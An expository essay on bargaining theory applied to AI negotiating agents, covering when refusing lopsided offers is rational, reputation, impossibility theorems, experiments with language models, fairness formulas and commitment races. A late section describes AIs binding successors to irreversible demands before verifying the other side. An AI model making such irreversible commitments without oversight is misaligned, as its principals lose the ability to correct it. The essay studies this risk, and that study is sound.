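Commenters on Mikhail Samin's *How to Give in to Threats* (2024), which extends the rule to threats, pointed out a similar problem when the proposer can make a second offer. If the agent considers each offer afresh, the proposer can repeat the 90–10 offer until the agent randomly accepts. If the agent instead accepts only fair offers after one refusal, the proposer can still open with 90–10, which succeeds 55% of the time, and fall back on 50–50 when it fails. This earns the proposer 72 on average, compared with 50 from a fair offer. One reply suggested refusing outright until the proposer makes its final offer, and randomising only over that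 one. This helps if the agent can recognise a final offer, but proposers have an incentive to pretend that an early offer is final.

### One private encounter

The deterrence defence looks weakest when the agent and the proposer meet only once, nobody else will hear what happened, and the proposer has already offered 10. With δ at 0, the inequality fails and the agent loses 10 by refusing.

Yet the proposer may have predicted the agent's response before making the offer, perhaps by reading the agent's code or testing offers on a copy. The agent's policy then affects the offer, even though the agent acts later. Suppose an agent that accepts everything is always offered 10, while an agent that refuses anything below 40 is offered 40 by proposers who predict it correctly and 10 by those who don't. If proposers predict correctly with probability r, the refusing policy earns 40r on average, which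 beats the accepting policy when r is above 0.25. Each refusal loses the agent the 10 it could have accepted, and the policy's gains come from the encounters where the proposer offers 40.

In a 2013 post, Yudkowsky treats it as obvious that an agent whose code others can read should refuse lopsided bargains. The objection is that carrying out the refusal is still irrational under causal decision theory, the standard academic account, which says an agent should choose the act with the best consequences. Once the agent has been offered the 10, that act is accepting, just as in backward induction. On this account, the agent would do best to look like it will refuse and then quietly accept.

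One reply is that a proposer who can predict the agent can also predict that it will quietly accept. An agent that makes an exception whenever a low offer arrives has a policy of accepting, so it will get the offers that accepting agents get. Yudkowsky defends an alternative called logical decision theory, in which the agent considers that the proposer may have reasoned about its decision while choosing an offer. On this view, rejecting the offer of 10 can be rational even after seeing it.

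This reply depends on how accurately the proposer can predict the agent's response. If the proposer is guessing from how AI agents generally behave, one agent's secret exception won't affect the offer, and the objection stands. *Ultimatum Game* concedes a similar point about people, who can't directly inspect each other's decision-making and arguably shouldn't act as if they could.

A second reply is compatible with causal decision theory. Somebody builds or configures an AI agent before any offers arrive. If proposers can inspect the agent, building one that refuses low offers causes better offers, so building it is rational under causal decision theory. Under the same theory, the agent still makes a mistake when it refuses a low offer that arrives anyway. These judgments don't conflict, because they concern different choices made at different times. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The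 evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, use the phrase "rationally irrational" for behaviour that can evolve in games like this one. A test of an AI agent is usually meant to assess its design, so the builder's choice matters more than whether the refusal was rational at the time.

In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2020), small neural networks trained by trial and error to earn rewards from bargaining sometimes used threats that classical game theory treats as empty, and got fairer splits by doing so.

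Proposers can have policies too, which is a harder problem for the policy argument. If a proposer will offer 10 whatever the agent is like, the agent's best response is to accept. A commenter on Samin's essay argues that the two sides are in the same position, because each gains by being the one that doesn't adapt. If a responder can profit from a policy of refusing 10, it can profit even more from refusing anything below 90, as long as the proposer gives way.

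Yudkowsky calls this "precommitment warfare" and says that nobody has derived a formal solution. His informal answer is to apply proportionate rejection in both directions. If an agent insists on 90, the proposer should offer that much no more than about 55% of the time, so that the demand earns no more than a fair split would. This removes the incentive to make extreme demands, but it depends on a notion of a fair split that the two sides may not share.

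The policy argument can therefore justify refusing in a private encounter when the proposer could predict what the agent would do and was free to respond to that prediction, even if no one hears about the refusal afterwards. If the proposer knew nothing about the agent's policy, refusing just loses the agent 10.

### One model in many negotiations

A widely used language model may never have a one-off encounter, because the same model may negotiate for thousands of principals. Anyone can pay for access and test how it responds to a 90–10 offer. A proposer who has seen one copy refuse, or has rehearsed against the model in private, has good evidence about how the next copy will respond. On this view, δ is close to 1 for the model as a whole, even if no two parties ever meet twice.

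However, the copies don't all behave alike, because each principal adds its own instructions, and a proposer may not know which model it is facing. Also, the principal whose agent refuses loses 10, while other principals get the better offers. So the refusal can leave the model's users better off overall and still be a bad deal for that principal.

Experiments on other games give some reason to doubt that the repetition across copies has much effect in practice. In the *CoopEval* benchmark (2026), six language models play games that pit individual gain against joint gain. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (2026), reports the results on a scale from 0 (everyone acts selfishly) to 1 (full cooperation). The models averaged 0.07 in single encounters and 0.59 when they played the same partner repeatedly, but only 0.32 when they met new partners who could see their recent history.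 Showing more of the history, including how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, lowered the average to 0.23.

A copy that meets a new counterparty each time has to rely on reputation, which helped these models less than repeated play did. Tewolde cautions that the benchmark tested particular versions of each arrangement, and a clearer reputation system might do better. None of the reported games was an ultimatum game.

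Tewolde also found that models cooperated more when they were given a score indicating that the other player tended to make similar decisions. But it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful comparison or an arbitrary control. If models use evidence of similarity this poorly, a model acting as proposer may not infer from one copy's refusal that the next copy will refuse too. A company that tests the agent before sending in its own negotiator could easily make that inference.

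A deployed model is always in a repeated game in the sense that there will be other negotiations, but the inequality doesn't depend on δ alone. The refusal also needs a realistic chance of changing later offers, and that chance, q, may be close to zero when proposers can't identify the model or don't learn from what its copies do.

### When deterrence cannot work

If nobody learns of the refusal, and nobody could have predicted it, q is 0. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* notes that concern for reputation supports cooperation only if reputations are accurate and widely known. A refusal is easy to misread because a proposer may take it for a software fault or assume that the agent had a better offer elsewhere. In the second case, the proposer learns to offer more to agents with good alternatives, which doesn't help an agent whose outside option is 0.

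Deterrence also fails if the proposer can't offer more. A buyer who has only 10 to spend on the agent's part of the work will still have only 10 after a refusal. Yudkowsky compares this to a disappointing grain harvest, which nobody should refuse in the hope of making the field yield more. People seem to distinguish between proposers who can't offer more and those who won't. In an experiment he cites by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, responders accepted $2 out of $10 far more readily when they knew that the proposer couldn't offer more.

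Unfortunately, a proposer can arrange to be unable to change its offer. One commenter on Samin's essay gives the example of customer service staff whose job is to turn people away with nothing and who have no authority to discuss terms. Refusing won't change what the employee offers today, but it might change what the company allows its staff to offer next year. The agent has to judge whether anyone with the power to change the offer will notice the refusal and have a reason to respond.

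An impasse can also harm third parties. Suppose the contract supplies a clinic, and a failed deal harms its patients by the equivalent of 50. Counting them, the refusal has to bring in more than 60, so even if it is certain to work, δ must exceed two thirds instead of a quarter. Even then, refusing may not be justified, because the later gains go to the agent's principal while the patients keep the loss. Tewolde argues that when we evaluate cooperation, we should ask who benefits and who is harmed, since agents can also cooperate in ways that hurt other people. The same applies to a refusal. Higher offers to the principal next year don't compensate patients who never agreed to take a loss for the agent's bargaining position.

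## When is a refusal ordinary hard bargaining?

A deterrent refusal pays off, if at all, in later deals. Hard bargaining has to pay off in this one: the agent turns down 10 because it expects the proposer to come back with more. Suppose it thinks that holding out will bring 40 with probability p and will otherwise end the talks with nothing for either side. Refusing is then worth 40p on average, which beats a certain 10 when

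40p > 10, or p > 0.25.

A lower chance of getting 40 is enough to justify refusing if the first offer might still be available afterward. If the agent has an even chance of still getting the 10 after failing to get 40, refusing is better on average at any p above 1/7. If the proposer will leave the 10 on the table whatever happens, the agent loses only time by asking for more. But an agent whose principal must avoid ending up with nothing needs better odds than the formula implies.

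The gamble looks worse when we count both sides' payoffs. If p is one half, the agent expects 20 instead of 10, but the proposer expects 30 instead of 90, so together they expect 50 instead of 100. They could avoid this loss by signing at 60–40 immediately, but they don't because neither knows what the other would accept. The proposer hopes the agent will settle for 10, and the agent can't tell whether the proposer would give up 40.

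### Why sensible negotiators miss good deals

Better negotiating rules can reduce this loss, but they can't always eliminate it. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983). They considered a seller who owns an item and a buyer who may want it, and made four assumptions:

- Each side knows its own valuation but not the other's, and the two valuations are independent.
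- The possible valuations overlap, so trade would sometimes help both sides and sometimes not.
- Each side wants the most money on average and will misrepresent its valuation if that pays.
- Either side can walk away, and no outsider puts money in.

Under these assumptions, no procedure can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does. This is true of haggling, sealed bids and even a trusted mediator.

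A buyer who would pay 90 can always act like one who would pay 60, so it will reveal its true value only if that leaves it at least as well off as pretending. The same is true of the seller. In any procedure that secures every worthwhile trade, the amounts needed to keep both sides honest add up, on average, to more than the trades create. A fixed price of 50 gives nobody a reason to lie, but it prevents a sale between a buyer who would pay 45 and a seller who would take 20.

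Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a simple case in the same year. The buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Both write down a price, and if the buyer's bid is at least the seller's ask, they trade at the price halfway between the two. In one equilibrium, the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4, so they trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4.

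1. The buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost half the time.
2. It exceeds the cost by at least 1/4 with probability (3/4)²/2, or 9/32.
3. So 9/16 of the mutually beneficial pairs trade, and 7/16 of them fail to.
4. The failures are the deals with the least to gain. Trading whenever v exceeds c would create 1/6 on average, and this equilibrium creates 9/64, which is 27/32 of that, or about 84%.

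Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no voluntary, self-financing procedure can achieve more than 27/32 of the possible gains in this case. Even the best procedure leaves nearly half of the worthwhile deals unsigned.

The ultimatum format does a little worse here. A buyer who can make only one take-it-or-leave-it offer does best by offering half of what the item is worth to it. Half of the worthwhile deals then fail, but the rest produce three quarters of the possible gains. Each refusal is correct because the seller would have lost money by accepting. More generally, *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) reports that Brustle and colleagues proved that letting a randomly chosen side make the offer secures at least half of the best achievable gains, however the valuations are distributed.

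The theorem doesn't cover every impasse. If both sides know that a contract creates 100 and that neither has an alternative, the valuations don't overlap, and a standing rule of splitting everything equally would produce a deal every time. An agent that knows these facts and still refuses the 90–10 offer can't justify the refusal by uncertainty about whether a deal is worthwhile, because it can only be uncertain about how firm the proposer is.

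In other situations, uncertainty can block trade even when everyone knows that trade would help. George Akerlof's example is the market for used cars, where sellers know the quality and buyers don't. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to its owner, and is worth 50% more to the buyer. If the price is 60, only owners who value their machines below 60 will sell. Those machines are worth an average of 30 to their owners and 45 to the buyer, so the buyer loses 15 on average. The buyer also loses on average at every other price, and so should refuse them all.

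### Before and after the facts are known

In Chatterjee and Samuelson's example, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, a seller with a cost of 30 asks 45. The buyer values the item at 50 and bids about 42, so they don't trade and forgo a joint gain of 20. To someone who can see both valuations, the seller seems to have lost the sale by asking too much.

But the seller knew only its own cost and the spread of bids it might face. By asking 45, it would sell 45% of the time and earn 10.1 on average, compared with 67.5% of the time and 7.6 if it asked for its true cost of 30. Asking 45 was the right choice, and would have been even if the evaluator had seen the seller fail to sell five times in a row.

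Evaluators of AI agents are especially prone to this error because they usually wrote both sides' private instructions. They can see at once that a deal was possible, but neither agent could.

If 100 agents each refuse the 90–10 offer when refusing gives them a true one-half chance of getting 40, about 50 of them will get 40 and the rest will get nothing. An evaluator who grades by results will praise about half of them and fault the others for the same decision.

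*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) graded decisions partly by hindsight. Players traded coloured chips in groups of three, and each had private values for most of the colours. In one game, a player declined a profitable trade late on, never made up the lost gain, and finished with chips worth $14.90 instead of $15.00. The researchers call this "unforced regret". The term describes the result accurately, but whether declining was a mistake depends on what the player could reasonably expect from the remaining turns.

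Outcomes are better evidence of an agent's judgment when there are many of them. Suppose an agent refuses 200 offers of 10, each time hoping for 40, and gets 40 only 20 times and nothing otherwise. It has averaged 4 per encounter when it could have had 10. Refusing breaks even if the chance of getting 40 is a quarter, and at those odds bad luck would be very unlikely to leave the agent with only 20 successes. Any one of those refusals might have been sensible, but the agent in general overestimates its chances. Without such a record or other evidence about the odds, anyone could excuse any refusal as hard bargaining.

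### When waiting is informative

A refusal can also help the two sides learn which deals are possible. Any agent can claim its costs are high, so a proposer has little reason to believe the claim. A refusal is more convincing if an agent with low costs would have accepted the offer.

Suppose the proposer doesn't know whether carrying out the contract will cost the agent's side nothing or 25. A month's delay costs each side a tenth of what it gains from the deal. The proposer opens with 24 and will raise its offer to 26 if the agent refuses.

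- An agent with no costs accepts, because 24 now is better than 26 in a month, which is worth only 23.4 to it.
- An agent with costs of 25 refuses, because it would lose 1. It accepts 26 a month later and gains 1.

The proposer learns the agent's costs from its response, and both kinds of agent end up with a deal. (The proposer should try this only if it is at least 79% sure that the agent has no costs. Otherwise it does better by offering 26 immediately.)

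Now suppose the proposer opens with 10 and everyone expects an offer of 26 a month later. The agent with no costs will refuse too, since 26 after a month's delay is worth 23.4 now, which is better than 10. Both kinds of agent refuse, so the proposer doesn't learn which kind it faces, and the delay destroys a tenth of the gains. The agent was still right to refuse. The waste comes from an opening offer that neither kind of agent would accept.

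Delay also fails as a signal of strength when it is too easy. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a study of language models bargaining over supply contracts, point out that a round of offers between models takes seconds. An agent in a weak position can then hold out as easily as one in a strong position, so a few extra refusals are poor evidence of strength. Because rounds are so quick, those refusals also do little harm unless they end the talks.

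### Pretending to be stubborn

An agent may also gain by appearing unable to compromise. In *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), the economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul assume that each side has a small chance of being a stubborn type, which makes one demand and never accepts less. Ordinary negotiators can imitate this type. Each side then waits for the other to give way, and the longer a side holds out, the more likely it seems to be truly stubborn.

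Suppose the contract is worth 100, but the proposer demands 90 and the agent demands 40. Each month of delay reduces what each side eventually gets by about a tenth.

1. The agent could give way now and take 10. Waiting a month costs it about 1, and it gains 30 if the proposer gives way first. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of that is more than 1 in 30, or about 3% a month.
2. The proposer could give way now and take 60. Waiting a month costs it about 6, and it also gains 30 if the agent gives way first. It needs a chance of about 20% a month.
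3. In equilibrium, each side gives way at exactly the rate that keeps the other willing to wait. So the agent gives way at a rate of about 20% a month, and the proposer at about 3%.
4. An agent that was this likely to give way, and hasn't, soon looks truly stubborn. The proposer's reputation grows much more slowly, and in equilibrium it makes up the difference by often giving way at the very start.

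If each side has a 1% chance of being stubborn, the proposer gives way immediately about 98% of the time. The greedier demand is weaker because it leaves the other side little to lose by waiting. This result assumes that both sides are equally patient and equally likely to be stubborn. If half of all proposers who demand 90 really could not lower their demand, the agent would instead accept the 10 immediately about 36% of the time.

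When neither side gives way at the start, the standoff can last for months. The proposer gradually learns something about the agent's stubbornness, but neither side learns anything about the contract, which both already knew was worth 100. If both are ordinary negotiators pretending to be stubborn, the delay is pure waste.

### How often people fail to agree

Researchers who study real negotiations can't see the parties' private valuations, so they have to estimate how many good deals failed. The economist Bradley Larsen did this for wholesale used-car auctions in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (2021). When the highest bid in these auctions falls short of the seller's secret minimum, the buyer and seller haggle by exchanging offers. Using data on 270,000 cars, Larsen estimated that the sales achieved between 80% and 91% of the gains that the best possible procedure could have achieved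 given the parties' private information, so even these professionals lost more than private information made unavoidable.

Amateurs appear to miss deals often. Joachim Freyberger and Larsen estimated that, for a typical product on eBay, more than a third of negotiations fail even when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. Chatterjee and Samuelson's example has a failure rate of 44%, so the eBay rate is compatible with competent bargaining, though it doesn't prove that eBay's users are competent bargainers.

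### Language models bargaining over supply contracts

In Liang and Xu's main experiment, nine language models each negotiated against a copy of themselves, 2,160 times in total. The seller's production cost was 30 per unit, and the buyer could resell each unit at 60. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. They exchanged offers on quantity and payment for up to ten rounds, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

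Trade was worthwhile with either kind of buyer, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule out full agreement here. Liang and Xu compared the models with an equilibrium in which rational players always agree.

| | Language models | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Rounds with a high-demand buyer | 2.88 | 1.00 |
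| Rounds with a low-demand buyer | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Share of possible gains, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of possible gains, after the cost of delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

The last row overstates the practical loss. Liang and Xu told the models that each round would shrink their payoffs, by as much as 60% in some conditions, and they describe the result as a stress test.

In the equilibrium, when the seller makes the first offer, a high-demand buyer accepts it and a low-demand buyer refuses and makes a counteroffer, so the seller can infer low demand from a refusal. In the rows on high and low demand, the models took about three rounds with either kind of buyer, so a seller could infer very little from how long a buyer held out. A seller could infer more from the buyers' offers. When buyers moved first, those with high demand asked for 78 units on average, and those with low demand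 asked for 42.

Holding out helped the stronger models get a larger share. When GPT-5.2 was the buyer, it got 52.3% of the gains against GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from the same company, but only 37.9% against a copy of itself. Liang and Xu attribute GPT-5.2's success as a seller to its willingness to delay. In the mixed pairings, negotiations lasted 0.43 rounds longer when GPT-5.2 was the seller than when GPT-5-mini was, and all 480 ended in a deal. This is the most defensible kind of hard bargaining, because it changed who got the money without losing any deals.

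The models' more common mistake was agreeing when they should have refused. Only 24 of the 2,160 negotiations ended in an impasse, but in 6.5% of all negotiations at least one side signed a contract it should have expected to lose money on, despite instructions to reject such terms. An evaluator who looked only at the agreement rate would have counted these contracts as successes. Most of them came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, two older models that don't reason at length before answering. The three strongest models never signed such a contract when negotiating against themselves.

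Agreement rates can also be misleading because the software that counts agreements can miss some. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 negotiations per condition with each of two models. Their program at first recorded some agreements as impasses. After they corrected it, the measured agreement rate for one of the models was about 97% when the models talked freely.

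### More refusals and more gains

Negotiators can refuse often and still do well as a group. Qian and colleagues ran their chip-trading game with 216 people and then replayed it with groups of language models and of statistical agents. The statistical agents start with a range of guesses about how much the others value their chips. Each proposes the trade for which the gain, multiplied by the chance that somebody will accept, is highest. After a refusal, they all discard any guess under which the trade would have been accepted.

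These agents asked for more than they gave, and the others rejected many of their proposals. Yet they achieved the largest share of the possible gains in all three versions of the game.

| Chip colours | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Statistical agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 69% | 42% | 74% |
| 3 | 59% | 62% | 42% | 80% |
| 4 | 54% | 54% | 37% | 73% |

The statistical agents' lead over people and GPT-4o was clear in the games with three or four colours, but could be due to chance in the two-colour game. The language models, both from 2024, made concessions and had few offers refused, but their trades achieved less. In the three-colour game, the average completed trade gained the proposer $3.17 among the statistical agents, $1.21 among people and $0.44 among copies of GPT-4o.

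Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the game suits the statistical agents. Proposers lost only a turn when they were refused, and the researchers had programmed responders to accept any trade that benefited them, as the proposers assumed. The same agents would misread refusals from people who reject unequal offers on principle, and might do much worse against them. But the result shows that a high rejection rate isn't evidence of poor bargaining when the players can learn from a rejection and try again.

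### What dominance gains and costs

Negotiations break down more often when people instruct their agents to be tough. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 278 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The agents held 180,098 negotiations, including some over the price of a chair and others over several issues in a rental or job contract. A language model rated each set of instructions for warmth and for dominance, meaning how firmly the agent pressed its own interests.

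Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they were more likely to reach an impasse. In the price negotiations, they still did better overall, even counting the failed talks. In the multi-issue negotiations, dominance gave no significant overall advantage. Warm agents got fewer points per deal in the multi-issue negotiations but did better overall because they reached more deals.

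This is a large-scale example of the inequality from the start of the section. Pressing for more is worthwhile when the gains from better terms outweigh the losses from failed deals, and whether they did differed between negotiations over a simple price and those over a contract with several parts. The evidence is correlational because participants wrote their own instructions, so dominant agents may have differed from submissive ones in other ways too.

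One agent, called "The Art of the Deal", was told to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents routinely walked away from it, and its negotiations ended in impasse so often that it struggled to claim value.

Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other side treats it coldly. An agent facing the 90–10 offer with an outside option of 0 is in that position, and a proposer that knows this has less reason to fear that the agent will leave. That lowers p and weakens the case for refusing.

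Language models may not make this kind of calculation. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), models haggled over a car, and some were given a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The models identified these priorities early and accurately in their written reasoning, but the information didn't reliably help the side that had it. When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had one. The final terms also depended far more on the first price mentioned than on what either side valued. A model that refuses 10 because its opening demand was 50 hasn't estimated p, however well it describes the proposer's position. The experiments used two open models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

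## Who has failed when each side thinks the other's offer is unfair?

Sometimes the two sides disagree about which deals are lopsided. Suppose two agents are dividing the 100. One represents a company that did 60% of the work, and it thinks shares should follow contribution. The other represents a company that needs 60 to cover its debts, and it thinks shares should follow need. Each offers the other 40, both refuse, and both get nothing. Their demands are incompatible, meaning they add up to more than the surplus.

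Neither agent is bluffing, and both know what the contract is worth. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023) lists equity, equality and need as rival principles for judging whether a negotiated outcome is fair. It suggests that the parties have to build a shared understanding of fairness as they negotiate. Two agents that only exchange final offers have no chance to do that.

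### Formulas that disagree

Economists have devised formulas for dividing gains fairly. If the 100 is money and both outside options are 0, the best-known formulas give a 50–50 split, because they don't include contribution or need and the two sides are otherwise in the same position. When the positions differ, the formulas can conflict with one another too.

Suppose two companies are sharing 100 hours on a machine. They get nothing without an agreement, and they can't pay each other. Company A gains 1 from each hour and could use all 100. Company B gains 1.5 from each hour but has only 60 hours of work.

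- The equal-gains rule, or egalitarian solution, gives both sides the same gain and makes it as large as possible.
- The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two gains. If B gets h hours, the product is (100 − h) × 1.5h, which is largest when h is 50.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution compares each side's gain with the most it could have hoped for, which is 100 for A and 90 for B. It gives both the same fraction of that maximum, here 62.5%.
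- The utilitarian rule maximises the total gain, so B gets all the hours it can use.

| Rule | Hours for A | Hours for B | A's gain | B's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 62.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 56.25 | 118.75 |
| Nash | 50 | 50 | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| Largest total | 40 | 60 | 40 | 90 | 130 |

Companies A and B can each defend a demand for 60 hours, A by appealing to equal gains and B by appealing to the largest total. Both formulas are impartial, in that swapping the companies' names would change nothing, and neither leaves any possible gain unused.

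B's limit of 60 hours doesn't affect the Nash solution, since B can use 50 hours either way. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, however, B's share would rise from 37.5 hours to 50 if B had work for all 100. The equal-gains rule has a different weakness because it requires a common unit for comparing A's gains with B's. Stastny and colleagues compare these four formulas on five properties that theorists find attractive, and none has all five.

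An evaluator who adopts one formula therefore takes a side. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) uses the Nash solution as the benchmark for AI negotiators, partly because rational bargainers who take turns making offers converge on it. But this convergence is a prediction about one bargaining procedure, and it doesn't show that the result is fair. By this benchmark, both demands for 60 hours are wrong.

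The formulas do rule out some demands. If A asked for 90 hours, it would gain 90 and leave B with 15, which is far from anything in the table. Stastny and colleagues give the example of choosing between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). No impartial formula would choose (1, 11), so a player who holds out for it can't claim an honest disagreement about fairness. That claim is much more plausible for a demand of 60 hours than for one of 90.

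(If the companies could pay each other, B could use 60 hours and pay A 25. Each would then gain 65, which is better for both than the equal-gains split. Some disputes about fairness persist only because nobody has looked for such a trade.)

### When agents with different norms meet

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them to see whether they could overcome such disagreements. Two of their four games had one obvious way to cooperate. These were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game in which players collect coins on a grid and are tempted to take each other's.

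The other two games had several efficient outcomes, which the players ranked differently. In the simpler one, each player repeatedly chooses B or S. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If their choices differ, both get nothing. Both choosing B maximises the total payoff, while both choosing S maximises the smaller payoff.

In the more complex game, also played on a grid, the players can collect a "cooperation" coin only by stepping on it together, and one of them benefits more from it. Each player can also collect "disagreement" coins of its own colour without the other's help. Collecting only cooperation coins maximises the players' combined payoff. A norm that penalises inequality also allows the player who benefits less to take an occasional disagreement coin.

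One type of agent learned to maximise a fixed welfare function and to punish a partner that deviated from it. The researchers scored each pair from 0 (a complete failure to cooperate) to 1 (the best possible result under at least one of the experiment's norms). This method lets an evaluator measure cooperation without deciding which norm is right.

In the games with one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, scores fell slightly when the agents shared a norm and sharply when they didn't. The table gives the scores for the more complex bargaining game, including agents that could follow either norm.

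| First player's norm | Second player: total only | Second player: inequality-averse only | Second player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The same two rigid norms scored 0.12 when assigned one way and 0.92 when swapped between the agents. A likely explanation is that norms clash only when each favours the player who holds it. If the contributor's agent followed a norm of dividing by need and the needy company's agent followed a norm of dividing by contribution, each would ask for 40 and offer 60, so they would easily agree.

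Rigid agents in this game sometimes mistook the other norm for cheating and punished it. In the simpler game they didn't make that mistake, but they had no way to respond to a different norm, so they kept clashing.

The adaptable agents started with one norm from a list. They picked again at random if the partner seemed to be following another norm, and they punished only what looked like real cheating. In the pairing that scored 0.12, making the second player adaptable raised the score to 0.69, and making the first player adaptable raised it to 0.91.

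But a partner can take advantage of an adaptable agent. An agent that accepts both norms follows the inequality-averse one whenever its partner accepts nothing else. A company that expects to meet adaptable agents therefore has a reason to deploy a rigid one, and if both companies do this, they are back at 0.12. The risk of a clash gives each company some reason to deploy an adaptable agent, but each would prefer that the other do so.

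Stastny and colleagues also proved a limit on how well unexploitable agents can do. Suppose each agent's policy is the best response to a partner with the same norm. When two such agents with clashing norms meet, neither can get more than the other's norm would give it. In the 60–60 case, each gets at most 40, so the pair loses at least 20 of the 100. Agents can do better only by adopting policies that others can exploit.

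These were small neural networks with a hand-written list of norms, and the players were assumed to know each other's payoffs. Real companies hide their costs and needs, which makes it harder to tell a sincerely held norm from a greedy demand.

### Committing before seeing the other demand

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni describes how agents could end up with incompatible demands even if they are more capable of noticing a clash and working around it. The model has two phases. In the first, each agent can make credible commitments about how it will bargain, choose whether to learn of the other's commitments, or spend time preparing. In the second, each agent's chosen procedure determines its demand. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. If the agents have locked in incompatible demands, each takes its outside option.

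The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in its 2026 research agenda that matches the 60–60 case. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before either learns of the other's.

In a follow-up, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni explains why an agent might not want to look at the other's demand first. If others can detect which agents look, they can demand more from them, because an agent that looks is probably willing to adapt. The same problem arises if an agent promises to lower its demand whenever there is a clash, since others can then demand more from it. Two agents that reason similarly could still make incompatible demands, because they can share a theory of rational choice but differ in their evidence or in how they model the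 situation.

Two agents can clash without either making a mistake. Suppose an agent can ask for 40, which it always gets, or commit to 60 before seeing the other side's demand. It gets the 60 only if the other side asks for 40, and otherwise gets nothing. Committing to 60 earns more on average if the chance that the other side asks for 40 is above two thirds. Now suppose that exactly two thirds of agents ask for 40, the rest commit to 60, and everyone knows this. Both demands earn 40 on average, so no agent has a reason to change. Yet in one encounter in nine, both agents have committed to 60 and get nothing.

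Someone who sees only such an encounter has no basis for blaming one agent more than the other, because both made the same choice with the same information. If they announce their demands in turn, only the order of speaking decides which agent turns down the last offer.

Some clashes are still mistakes under this model. DiGiovanni rejects the claim that such failures are inevitable or rational in themselves. If an agent thought there was only a 10% chance that the other side's demand would be modest, committing to 60 would earn it 6 on average instead of 40. An agent can also commit carelessly. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. In both cases the agent's mistake is making the commitment, which it does before it refuses any offer.

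The model leaves out several things that matter for judging an agent. It covers only two agents at a time, so it doesn't include reputation, which can make a refusal benefit the agent later. It also assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that there is no private information, and it excludes the choices of the AIs' developers. DiGiovanni doesn't expect weaker credibility or private information to change which remedies look most promising. But the model is qualitative, so it can't be used to predict how often clashes will occur.

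In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) let participants in an experiment make credible commitments before an ultimatum game. Responders took advantage of this, but less than theory predicted.

### Saving part of the contract

An agent can avoid losing the contract's whole value without accepting the other side's idea of fairness. Under proportionate rejection, an agent that considers 60 its fair share accepts an offer of 40 with a probability just under 40/60, so the other side gains nothing by demanding 60 for itself. On average, the agent gets about 27 and the pair keeps about two thirds of the surplus.

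The rule saves more when the sides disagree less. It saves about 96% if each side thinks it deserves 51, about 82% if each thinks it deserves 55, and only 11% if each thinks it deserves 90.

In the 60–60 case, the rule still loses a third of the contracts between two sincere agents. Always accepting 40 would save all of those contracts, but it would also encourage other companies to claim they need 60 when they don't. The agent usually can't tell which needs are real, but it can follow the rule without knowing.

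A commenter on *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* suggested a rule that wastes less: each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. Here that is 40 each, the most that Stastny and colleagues' limit allows, and the remaining 20 goes to waste. But an agent's claim no longer affects its own payoff. If the second agent claimed 90 instead of 60, it would still get 40, while the first would fall from 40 to 10. As another commenter pointed out, even a slight wish to hurt the other side would be enough to cause trouble. Lowering an agent's own payoff each time it raises its claim would prevent this.

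Proportionate rejection, like any policy of refusal, loses the agent money if the other side won't adapt. Here the agent averages 27 when it could have had 40. In an earlier post, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni argues that an agent can't be confident that the other side will adapt.

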